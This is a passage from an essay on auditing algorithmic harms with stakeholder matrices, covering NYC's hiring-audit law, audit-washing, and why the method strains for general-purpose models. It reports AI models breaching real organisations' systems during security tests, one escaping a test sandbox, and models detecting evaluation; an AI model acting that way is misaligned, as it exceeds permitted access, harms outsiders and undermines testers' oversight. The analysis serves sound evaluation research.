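One of the systems could be the algorithm that the British government used in 2020 to predict A-level grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel the exams. According to Buçinca and colleagues, 40 per cent of students received lower grades than expected, poorer students suffered disproportionately, and universities struggled with unexpected admission numbers. A team should get credit for predicting the universities' difficulty, which is easy to miss, but not for writing "the algorithm may be unfair", which would be a safe guess about almost any algorithm.

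The main result would be recall:

recall = documented harms on the list ÷ all documented harms

Longer lists tend to have higher recall, so researchers should also calculate recall for the ten highest-ranked harms. In the invented results below, the 60 systems caused a total of 180 documented harms.

| Method | Harms listed per system | Documented harms on the full list | Documented harms in the top ten |
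|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 12 | 60 (33%) | 54 (30%) |
| Matrix | 20 | 81 (45%) | 72 (40%) |
| Matrix filled in by a language model | 800 | 144 (80%) | 63 (35%) |

On these figures, the language model finds by far the most harms, but an organisation that will address only ten would do better using a team and a matrix.

The test would have to prevent people and models from answering from memory. People in Britain would recognize the A-level algorithm even without its name, and a language model may have read hundreds of articles about it. The researchers would need to give the human teams obscure incidents and the language model incidents from after its training. Tang and colleagues added 1,688 newly documented incidents to their collection for November 2024 to June 2026, which may be enough to test an older model.

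Databases also record only the harms that somebody noticed and reported. A rejected applicant who never learns that software misread her answers will not appear in one. The study would therefore measure how well each method finds publicised harms. Researchers could not count every prediction without a matching record as a false alarm, since some of those harms may have happened but gone unreported.

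Alternatively, teams could seal their predictions before a system's release, and researchers could compare them with events two years later. Nobody could already know the outcomes, but the organisation must not see the predictions, because if it fixed the problems they described, accurate predictions would look wrong. Withholding a serious warning for two years would be hard to justify, so the test with past incidents is the better place to start.

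## Field studies of what organisations do with the findings

A list of harms, however accurate, helps only if someone changes the system in response. In the seven months after its audit, HireVue completed four of the 20 steps on ORCAA's task lists and left ten unfinished, but this is evidence from only one company. Other researchers have watched teams handle impact assessments, interviewed auditors, and checked whether employers obey a law on bias audits. Hardly any of the organisations they studied used an ethical matrix, so most of the evidence concerns audits and assessments in general.

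### From a red cell to a repair

Suppose the payments company's matrix has a red cell because the fraud algorithm freezes the accounts of too many customers with no other way to pay. The company needs five things to turn that finding into a repair:

1. **An owner.** One named person, such as the head of fraud prevention, has the job of reducing the freezes.
2. **A budget.** That person gets engineers to build an alternative, such as a text message to the customer before any freeze.
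3. **A deadline.** The company fixes a date for the change.
4. **A retest.** Someone other than the owner counts the freezes again afterwards.
5. **Power to stop.** If the count is still above the agreed limit, somebody can switch the algorithm off or block its release.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarises a paper in which Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argue that a company can write an assessment and then change nothing unless an outside body can compel it to act.

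Metcalf and colleagues also point out that a retest may measure only a proxy for the harm. Kozlowska, a sociologist at Microsoft, gives the example of a team that keeps the accuracy of its face recognition within 10 per cent across demographic groups. The team could pass every retest without learning what it is like for someone the software repeatedly fails to recognise.

None of the studies below follows individual findings through all five steps. Each shows part of the process, and in some organisations the process stops before it produces a finding.

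### "No responsible AI concerns"

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to do responsible AI (RAI) work, as companies usually call checking systems for unfairness and other harms. They observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions in 2023, and interviewed three data scientists and two members of the governance team that ran the programme.

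The governance team had prepared templates, step-by-step instructions and training, and coached colleagues through them. The data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. Another team completed its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

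This organisation had people in charge of the forms, but the people who built the models did not think it was their job to look for harms, let alone fix them. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly responsible. Data scientists had heard so much about race and gender bias that they assumed a project was safe if it involved neither race nor gender, and they overlooked risks such as privacy violations.

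The evidence comes from a single organisation, which did not allow recordings, so the researchers relied on their notes. They observed only meetings and working sessions, so they may have missed discussions of harms elsewhere.

### Stories for people who do not volunteer

Studies of tools for finding harms tend to attract people who already care about the subject. Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach people who didn't, so they advertised a study of how to evaluate machine learning and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. They recruited 29 practitioners, but later judged five of them to be committed advocates.

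Each practitioner assessed their own project against two fairness goals from Microsoft's impact assessment guide. They worked on the first goal without help. For the second, they could read short stories in which their system hurt someone. The researchers randomly assigned each practitioner one of two kinds of story.

GPT-4o wrote the stories for one group from a simple prompt. For the other group, it first built a matrix of harms and stakeholders, including unexpected stakeholders such as film producers for a film recommender. It wrote stories for the combinations, then rewrote and selected them to be surprising, concrete and severe. Nahar and colleagues call these "sticky stories". In one example, software that schedules lift repairs learns to keep postponing repairs to the accessible lift because few people use it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

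| Average per practitioner | Simple stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first goal, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second goal, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed for the first goal | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed for the second goal | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second list | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The group with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second goal as the other group, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as ten times. Some of the extra time went on reading, since practitioners could ask for up to three more stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five stories. The group also added more than four times as many new categories of harm. Some of this gain may have come directly from the stories, which the researchers had designed to cover a variety of harms.

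One practitioner working on code generation said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it". They spent two minutes on the first goal and listed no harms. They at first found the sticky stories very implausible, but then conceded that a model could be biased towards code written by English speakers. Two months later, they reported running safety checks on data before using it to train models.

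Nahar and colleagues had by then sent a follow-up survey to 25 of the 29, and nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group generally described concrete changes, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or having experts review data, while none of the three from the other group did. This is encouraging, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody inspected their products.

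The method shows people the two most severe stories it can produce, but a severity rating in ORCAA's matrix also depends on how likely the harm is and how many people it would reach. A team that responds to the most dramatic story may therefore neglect a less dramatic problem that affects thousands of customers. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 89 per cent of the sticky stories relevant to the systems they described, compared with 98 per cent of the simple ones.

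### A better form

Other researchers have tried to improve the templates. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes a template based on the EU AI Act, an American risk management framework and an international standard. Fourteen practitioners and six compliance experts at a large technology company helped revise it over four rounds.

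The researchers then had the template filled in for an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings to improve them. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared the result with a report in the usual format. They found that the new report was more complete and covered a broader range of impacts, and their average ratings for it were around 4 out of 5.

These ratings measure what people thought of a document. They don't show whether anyone changed the app because of the document, or whether the employees the app monitors would have been satisfied. Bogucka and colleagues note that published evaluations of such templates are rare. In one evaluation they cite, students played the roles of people in an organisation.

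Data scientists at the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed were already skipping sections of the template, so a more complete one would probably not have helped. Bogucka and colleagues recruited people who knew the EU AI Act and were working on AI projects, then asked them to suggest others. Such a group is likely to take a form more seriously than a data scientist with a client deadline.

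### New York City makes the audit compulsory

A law might force teams to pay attention if they ignore voluntary forms. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer using such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool.

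The law and its rules fix the groups and the metric. The auditor compares pass rates or scores by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and reports an impact ratio for each group, calculated like the adverse impact ratio. The auditor does not have to interview anyone. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the procedure is standard enough for the auditing firm Eticas to have built software to help automate it. They also list the law's treatment of demographic groups and its choice of ratios among the problems they found.

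Of the five things needed for a repair, the law provides a deadline for the audit and a kind of retest in the following year's audit. But it doesn't make anyone responsible for repairing a biased tool, and it lets an employer keep using one whatever the audit shows. Most employers that use these tools rent them from vendors, so the employer receives any bad result, while the vendor maintains the model and has no duty under this law.

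In the second half of 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts involved with the law (*Auditing Work*, 2024). Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate independent auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules left auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors who depend on the client's cooperation for this are in a weak position to make demands.

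### Few audits, and mostly good news

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results of a search that researchers organised in late 2023. 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents on employers' websites, spending up to half an hour on each employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
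| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The other 95 per cent had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that their software did not "substantially assist" the decision. The law could cover one employer but not another that used the same product, depending on how much weight each gave to the score. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

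In the audits that employers did post, only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the usual warning level. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

Selective publication could produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 50 get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the employers with higher ratios publish their audits but only one of the others does, 20 of the 21 published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, although only half of the 100 audits found one.

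Employers have a reason not to publish their audits, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they knew of one employer that had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later taken it down.

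More audits have become public since. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 from the first 16 months of enforcement. They describe extensive difficulty finding them, and the city keeps no central register.

*Null Compliance* contains one clear report of a change. An employer said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The law apparently led the employer to stop using the tools on the people the law protects, without making the tools any fairer for everyone else.

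### When the state checked the city

New York City's AI hiring law relies on the city to act on complaints. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's first two years of enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

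The city had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached the right department, so a low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised better training, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes should help it catch faulty audits, but they will not give it power under this law to stop an employer from using a biased tool, because a bad audit result does not violate the law.

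### What interviews would have changed

Leaving out interviews made the law's audits narrower. They do not cover age or disability, and employers may omit any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Employers had left out a fifth of the impact ratios in the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Such an audit could therefore leave out both the disability and the ethnicity of an applicant like D.K., the Deaf and Indigenous woman in the complaint against HireVue and Intuit.

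Applicants might also have warned the city that they would struggle to use the notices and audits. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. None of the audits they found explained the results well enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Applicants also need to know how biased the human reviewers are, but employers don't have to publish that.

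But interviews would not have solved the law's main problems, which were that employers could decide the law did not apply to them and had legal reasons to hide a bad result. Adding interviews to the audit might even have made employers more reluctant to publish it, because the interviews would have given plaintiffs more evidence.

Using a fixed metric also let researchers compare hundreds of ratios from different companies and notice that they were suspiciously good, which would have been much harder with coloured grids.

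New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in employment decisions, affect employees.

### Audit-washing

A weak audit may be worse than no audit if it reassures people. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company is following norms and laws. It attributes the problem to vague standards and recommends settling who conducts an audit, what it covers, why, and how.

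Its main case is the civil rights audit that Facebook, now Meta, commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led the work. In the final report, in 2020, her team called Facebook's approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal" and criticised the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals. Rashad Robinson, who ran the campaign group Color of Change, said the recommendations were only as good as the action Facebook took on them.

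This is an odd example of false assurance, because the report was public and damning. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors were independent. The process failed after the findings, because the company made no firm commitments in the report and nobody could enforce the recommendations. HireVue's partial quotation of its own audit fits the charge of audit-washing better.

An auditor could reply that a voluntary audit is better than none, which is true if the company would otherwise have done nothing, since even a few repairs are then a gain. Murphy defended her audit of Facebook in similar terms in 2021, writing that the company's later crisis had overshadowed many of the audit's important and tangible results. The argument fails if an audit satisfies regulators or customers who would otherwise have demanded more. Murphy's audit probably did not have that effect, because it gave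 critics more to complain about. An audit that only the client can read, or that the client can quote selectively, is more dangerous.

New York's experience also suggests that clear standards are not enough to prevent audit-washing. The city precisely specified the groups and the formula, but the public still saw an unusually flattering selection of results.

### Would a matrix fare any better?

The failures in these studies probably also occur in matrix-based audits, especially the lack of anyone with both the duty and the power to repair the system. The steps after a finding are much the same whether it came from a coloured cell in a matrix or an impact ratio. A data scientist can ignore either kind of finding, and a lawyer can advise a client to hide it.

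Retesting may be harder with a matrix. An auditor can recalculate an impact ratio every year, but a concern such as "candidates do not understand what the assessment measures" requires new interviews or a survey. A company could more easily declare such a concern resolved.

An ethical matrix based on interviews may get more attention from developers. Nahar and colleagues found that practitioners engaged with specific, surprising harms from their own systems, and interviews can supply real examples of such harms. Interviewees also know that an audit took place and can ask what came of it, unless the client has required them to keep it confidential. Neither advantage has been tested in a company.

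Studies of other matrices do not fill the gap. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, analysed 774 AI applications and designed seven matrices that compare how well a system needs to perform with how well it realistically can. A rough transcript, for instance, is useful for a voicemail but not for a trial. They tried the matrices on six case studies of their own and called this a preliminary assessment. Nahar and colleagues used a matrix to generate their sticky stories, but they also rewrote the stories to make them more surprising and severe, so the matrix may have contributed little to the result.

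To isolate the effect of an ethical matrix, researchers would need to follow teams with the same resources and authority to delay a release, give only some of them a matrix, and compare their products a year later.

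## Why listing stakeholders breaks down for general-purpose models

For every matrix described so far, the auditor started from a known use of the software, such as screening job applicants or flagging fraud, and worked out whom it could affect. A general-purpose model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, has no single use, so the auditor lacks that starting point.

In MIT Sloan Management Review, ORCAA recommends auditing language models one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest. This is good advice for an organisation that deploys a model, such as a charity with an eating disorder chatbot. It is much less help to the company that trains the model, because most of the uses don't exist yet when the company has to decide whether to release it.

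### An open list of uses

In ORCAA's method, the rows follow from the use:

rows = people affected by use 1 + people affected by use 2 + people affected by use 3 + …

A résumé-scoring tool has one use, so an auditor can list the stakeholders for that use as the rows of the matrix. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that developers intend general-purpose models, which the paper calls foundation models, to perform well on an unbounded set of uses. Each use can add stakeholders, so the auditor can never complete the list.

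Lists for a single use are often incomplete too, but the payments company's auditor can check hers by following a transaction from the purchase to the customer's appeal and noting everyone it affects. A general-purpose model has no single process to follow, so its auditor cannot tell how complete the list is.

The interviews run into the same difficulty, because ORCAA asks each representative "How could this system fail for you?" and it is unclear what "this system" refers to when the model is general-purpose. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a high-school teacher, who can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom. She would find it much harder to say whether a language model should put being respectful above conveying clear intentions, because the answer depends on what people use the model for. Even a small gap in the description of a system can derail the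 answers, as Buçinca and colleagues found when they left out what an employer's software did after it flagged an email.

The columns also depend on the use. All five imaginary systems in the experiment sorted cases into two classes, so each had false positives and false negatives. A chatbot that helps someone write a eulogy has neither, so somebody would have to decide what counts as failure before colouring any cell.

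### The cost of 500 matrices

An auditor could draw a matrix for every use that anyone can think of. If each use has 8 stakeholders and 6 concerns, and each cell takes 15 minutes, one matrix takes 12 hours to fill in.

| Uses | Cells | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 12 |
| 500 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 144,000 | 36,000 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, 500 uses would take one person more than three years, and 3,000 uses would take 20 years. The larger number is plausible, since Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks in a sample of conversations from November 2025. These figures exclude the time for interviews. At one interview per row, 500 uses would require 4,000 interviews.

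A large AI company could afford this. The 6,000 hours would cost $1.2 million at $200 an hour, and software that fills in cells could reduce that to almost nothing.

The bigger problem is that such software, like the tool Buçinca and colleagues built, needs a use to start from. A language model can propose uses, and some may surprise its developers, but nobody can rely on it to list the ones that no one has thought of yet. It also cannot interview people whom nobody has identified, and can only guess what they might say.

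New uses keep appearing after release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct kinds of task they had tried. New features add more uses. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, analysing and finding images and other media rose to 7.8 per cent of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026.

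### When the row is "everyone"

An auditor who gives up on drawing a matrix for each use might draw one for the whole model. Its rows would be broad groups such as users, non-users, businesses and the public. By OpenAI's count, more than a billion people use ChatGPT, so even the "users" row would cover people with little in common.

How a general-purpose model affects someone depends on how it is used, and the same person can be several kinds of stakeholder. A nurse might be a user in the morning, when she asks a chatbot about drug doses. That afternoon she might be a subject, when a hospital scores her job application with software built on the same model, and a bystander, when a colleague's AI assistant summarises an email that mentions her. As a user she wants full answers about drugs, but if she has a teenage son, she may want the model to refuse him the same answers.

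Mepham could handle the overlap between dairy farmers and consumers with separate rows because the milk hormone created only a few roles. For the nurse, the auditor would need a row for each role in each use, which brings back the 500 matrices. (Splitting rows by combinations of characteristics, which is hard enough for one hiring tool, would multiply them again.)

### Who can fix what the interviews find

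Other companies also change the model after its developer has assessed it. They train it further on their own data, give it standing instructions or connect it to other software. Each change can add stakeholders. A model that only answers questions affects mainly the person asking, but once a company lets it send emails, it also affects everyone who receives one. Models now take actions like this more often. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) said that sessions with Claude increasingly consist of long-running tasks that the model carries out itself.

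The developer's matrix would therefore describe a system that few people use in that form, while the deployer's would describe the system as people use it, which the deployer may not be able to repair. Suresh and colleagues discuss software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. A clinic could learn from interviews that the software mistranscribes patients who speak a particular dialect, but it would probably have too few recordings to test the problem properly or fix it. The company that trained the model could do more, but it has had no contact with the patients.

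*Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) raises a similar concern about teachers, who are likely to be consulted only about how to use a model, after others have chosen its tasks and training data. Their input at that stage can affect lesson plans but can change little about the model.

Suresh and colleagues doubt that better consultation would solve this. They argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost everyone. One cause is that a few large companies control the models and have little reason to share decisions. The other is that local knowledge, the reason for consulting people, loses most of its value when the answer has to apply everywhere. Public ownership of a model would remove only the first cause.

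### Harms that reach a whole population

A grid is useful because it shows which people a system helps and which it hurts. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the auditor would colour the column for that risk red for patients, teachers, businesses and every other row. When a harm falls on everybody, a plain list of harms would be just as useful.

Interviews with stakeholders are also less informative for general-purpose models. A rejected job applicant knows things about her own life that an auditor doesn't, but a future victim of an epidemic knows no more than anyone else about how a model might contribute to one. The auditor would learn more from a virologist, even though the virologist is no more at risk than other people. The public still has a claim to be heard on how much risk is acceptable and who may impose it, but these are questions about consent, and the answers will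 not help auditors identify the risks.

The colours would not help much either, since they depend partly on how likely the harm is. An auditor can reasonably estimate the likelihood of frozen accounts from past data, but two informed people could differ by a factor of a thousand on how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is and both colour the cell red.

### Harm before release

A matrix completed only when an organisation starts using a frontier model may come too late, because even testing can harm outsiders. In 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breached outside organisations' systems during security tests run by the evaluation company Irregular. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the four companies in late July and that they informed the public separately, with Google last.

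The models were supposed to attack only imaginary targets. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that OpenAI's test environment should have been cut off from the internet but was not, and that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

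These organisations had not bought the models, used them or agreed to the tests. Nobody could have interviewed them beforehand, because nobody knew that a made-up name belonged to a real organisation. To include them by name, a list of stakeholders would have had to cover every organisation with a website.

A general row for outsiders whom a test might reach would have been worth including in the matrix, because it might have led someone to check whether the test environment was really isolated. But that check is an engineering task, and the people running the test already thought they had isolated it. In a separate case the same summer, OpenAI's models got out of an internal test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reading the matrix more carefully would not have revealed that flaw. Claims Journal's *AI Firms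 Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI companies and security firms are reconsidering how they run such tests.

### How concentrated is the use?

The argument so far assumes that the uses are too varied for an auditor to assess them all. But a few uses may account for most of what people do, in which case an auditor could assess only those. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published usage data.

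| Data | How the company sorts it | Share of the largest categories |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | About two dozen topics | Top four: 48% |
| Claude's website, November 2025 | Over 3,000 work tasks | Top ten: 24% |
| Claude's website, February 2026 | Work tasks | Top ten: 19% |
| Claude inside other companies' software, February 2026 | Work tasks | Top ten: 33% |
| Claude's chat and office products, spring 2026 | Over 30 types of output | Top three: 43% |

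The ChatGPT figures, which *How2Everything* (2026) reproduces, are 18.3 per cent for requests for specific information, 10.6 per cent for editing text, 10.2 per cent for tutoring and 8.5 per cent for how-to advice. The February figures for Claude come from a March report by Anthropic (2026). The three most common outputs in Anthropic's June report were explanations, documents and guidance. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It also found that use is concentrated in a small set of high-volume tasks and that the rest is varied.

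AI use is fairly concentrated, but how concentrated it looks depends largely on how finely each company sorts it. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the companies' methods. Anthropic matches each conversation to a list of specific occupational tasks, while OpenAI uses broader work activities and its own set of topics. The same conversations will look more concentrated when sorted into two dozen topics than when sorted into 3,000 tasks.

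These categories don't identify the people affected, so they aren't use cases in ORCAA's sense. "Editing text" could mean revising a student's essay, which affects hardly anyone but the student, or a landlord's eviction notice, which affects a family. A single matrix for "editing text" would nominally cover a tenth of ChatGPT's messages, but the auditor who wrote it would not know whom to interview.

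The data are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers individual accounts but not organisations' accounts or OpenAI's coding product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the companies choose the categories and do not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot re-sort them by who might be harmed.

Even with perfect data, an auditor could assess nearly all of a model's use and still miss many of the rare, severe harms. Suppose people have a billion conversations with a model each week, and an auditor has assessed the uses that account for 99 per cent of them. Suppose also that one in ten million of these conversations leads to grave harm, compared with one in 100,000 of the rest. The unassessed 1 per cent would then account for about half of the roughly 200 conversations that lead to grave harm each week.

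| | Conversations | Rate of grave harm | Grave harms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed uses | 990 million | 1 in 10 million | 99 |
| Other uses | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

The auditor has covered 99 per cent of the use but only half of the harm. The average would matter little if one of the 100 harms in the second row were a catastrophe.

Anthropic's review of its tests, for example, found such events in three of 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. Someone who inspected 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them.

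For everyday harms, a better reply is that much of the use of these models is concentrated in a few kinds of task. If a tenth of ChatGPT's messages are requests for tutoring, then a good matrix for tutoring, drawn up with students and teachers, could improve a product that tens of millions of people use to learn. An auditor with limited time should start with a common use like this, or with a less common one that is more dangerous.

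### Stakeholders who turn up again

Another reply is that new uses rarely affect new kinds of people. Most hospitals, for example, have patients, nurses, doctors and insurers. If 500 uses fell into 20 fields, each with 12 types of stakeholder and 10 concerns, the auditor would fill in 2,400 cells instead of 24,000, which would take 600 hours instead of 6,000.

Suresh and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, with a shared layer for each field between the general model and the individual product. In that layer, patients' groups, clinicians and others would work out the common risks once. They might require, for example, that a model not repeat known biases in how medicine assesses pain. Each hospital would inherit that requirement and add its own concerns. Patients' groups could also pool their recordings, which would help the clinic that has too few.

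Anthropic's data offer some support, since almost all the work tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in earlier ones. However, its software can only match conversations to an existing list of job tasks, so it would classify a new kind of use as one of those tasks. The finding also covers only tasks, and a task that has appeared before can still affect new groups of people.

The reply is convincing for fields with settled institutions, where it makes the number of cells much more manageable. It is weaker for a harm that belongs to no field. The organisations that the test models breached shared only an internet connection, and no patients' group or teachers' union would have represented them. Every matrix could include a row for "bystanders", but its contents would have to change each time, and filling it in would depend on someone already suspecting what might go wrong.

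### What an incomplete list is worth

A defender of the matrix might concede all this and say that no safety list is complete. O'Neil claimed only that the matrix stops people from ignoring obvious problems. A developer who listed a hundred groups before releasing a model would surely notice some that it would otherwise have missed, which is an improvement on having no list.

Whether an incomplete list of harms is good enough depends on which harms are missing. If the listed harms are typical of all the harms, finding 80 per cent of them is about 80 per cent as useful as finding them all, but if one harm is far worse than the rest, finding 99 out of 100 may be of very little use. People also tend to list harms they have seen or read about, so they are especially likely to miss an unprecedented one. ORCAA acknowledges this limit in red teaming, where testers try to provoke a model into harmful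 behaviour but cannot test for risks that nobody has imagined.

An incomplete list can also do damage if a company presents it as complete. HireVue did something similar with an audit of a single use. With a general-purpose model, companies would be more tempted to do this, and outsiders would find it harder to identify what was missing.

### Which parts of the method still work

Auditors assessing a general-purpose model as a whole cannot use a closed list of stakeholders as the matrix's rows. They also cannot rely on stakeholder representatives to reveal the worst dangers, because some victims cannot be identified in advance and others have no special knowledge of the threat.

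Comparing cells across the grid also fails, because a developer often has to choose one setting for many uses. Suppose people ask a model a million questions a week about dangerous doses of medicines. Of these, 1,000 come from people at risk of harming themselves, and the rest come from nurses, carers, students and worried parents. With a stricter setting, the model would refuse 600 of the 1,000 but also 5 per cent of the rest, or 49,950, which is about 83 legitimate questions for each dangerous one.

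The ratio looks like the one in the fraud example, but there the company knew who was harmed by each kind of error. A pharmacy would want the looser setting for its staff, a school would want the stricter one for its pupils, and each could justify its choice with its own matrix. The developer's default has to serve both, along with uses the developer doesn't know about, and no single matrix lists everyone whose interests the developer would have to weigh.

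The developer can avoid part of this problem by letting the pharmacy and the school choose their own settings. Both know who will use the product and whom it will affect, so they can draw up a matrix in the usual way, interviewing those people and checking the list of rows. For them, the method works about as well as it does for other software.

The developer can use parts of the method too. It can ask who bears each kind of error, split any group whose members want different things, agree on limits before it sees the results, and keep a row for outsiders during testing. But it needs another way to look for dangers that come from what the model can do, whoever is using it. For example, someone who uses the model to attack a hospital's computers will not prepare a matrix, and the matrix of a pharmacy that uses the same model will not include the attacker.

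## What has been tried instead for general-purpose and frontier models

Developers, auditors and regulators have tried several ways to assess general-purpose models without a complete list of the people affected. Some audit one product at a time. Others begin with the developer's organisation, a list of severe harms or a survey of the public.

*Algorithm Audits* divides the work of an ethical matrix into four tasks: identifying stakeholders, eliciting their concerns, setting priorities, and developing tests and repairs for the main risks. An audit of a single product can include all four, but approaches that deal with the model itself or the company behind it leave out at least one, usually the interviews used to elicit stakeholders' concerns.

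### One product at a time

On its website, ORCAA offers audits of generative AI, but only for specific use cases, as with any other algorithm. It rejects a universal checklist because too much depends on who uses a system and why.

ORCAA's sketch in MIT Sloan Management Review for Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, shows how an auditor could derive a set of tests from a grid. The sketch has four concerns.

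| Concern | Who has most at stake | ORCAA's test |
|---|---|---|
| Tessa gives helpful advice based on evidence | Everyone in the grid | Benchmark |
| Tessa gives toxic advice | Visitors with eating disorders (red) | Red teaming |
| A public failure destroys trust in the charity | The charity (red) | None of its own |
| Tessa costs less than the helpline | The charity | None |

ORCAA wants a red team to cover at least every red cell in the matrix and to include people ranging from developers to end users. For the first red cell, testers would pose as visitors and try to trick Tessa into breaking its own rules.

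The matrix helps because testers can use it to decide what counts as a failure. Tessa's harmful advice included keeping to a "safe daily calorie deficit", which many doctors would recommend to an overweight patient. A tester thinking of visitors in general might have let that answer pass, but one thinking of someone with anorexia would have stopped the test and reported it.

A benchmark is a set of questions with known correct answers. The charity would write one on eating disorders, test Tessa on it regularly and keep it up to date. ORCAA warns that a published benchmark may be in a model's training data, that developers may tune a model to the benchmark and neglect everything else, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. Keeping the questions private would avoid most of the problem with training data.

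ORCAA says that Tessa should have to meet targets to be released and to stay in service, but it gives no figures. Suppose the charity will accept toxic advice in at most one conversation in 1,000. A chatbot that fails at exactly that rate would get through 500 typical test conversations without a failure about 61 per cent of the time, so passing such a test is weak evidence that the rate is below the limit. Testers would need about 3,000 conversations without toxic advice to be 95 per cent confident of that. If Tessa had failed once in 1,000 conversations and served as many people as the helpline did in 2022, with one conversation each, it would have given toxic advice to about 70 people in a year.

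The second red cell has no test of its own. Preventing toxic advice would also protect the charity's reputation, but no test catches every bad answer, so the charity also needs to hear quickly about the ones that get through. It could have measured how long a complaint took to reach someone with the authority to switch Tessa off. In the end, screenshots of the advice circulated on Instagram.

ORCAA calls the sketch a thought experiment. In interviews, visitors might have raised concerns missing from the grid, such as who could read what they typed.

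ORCAA recommends auditing the uses with the highest stakes first, but an auditor can't rank uses this way without some idea of what could go wrong in each. ORCAA mentions a New York City government chatbot that wrongly told people landlords could refuse tenants on rental assistance and employers could take a share of workers' tips. A chatbot that explains city rules sounds much less dangerous than one for people with eating disorders, so auditors might not have reached it for a long time.

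Auditing products separately also wastes work. If 100 charities build chatbots on the same model, 100 auditors may discover the same flaw, and it may be one that none of the charities can fix.

### Separate audits for the company, the model and the product

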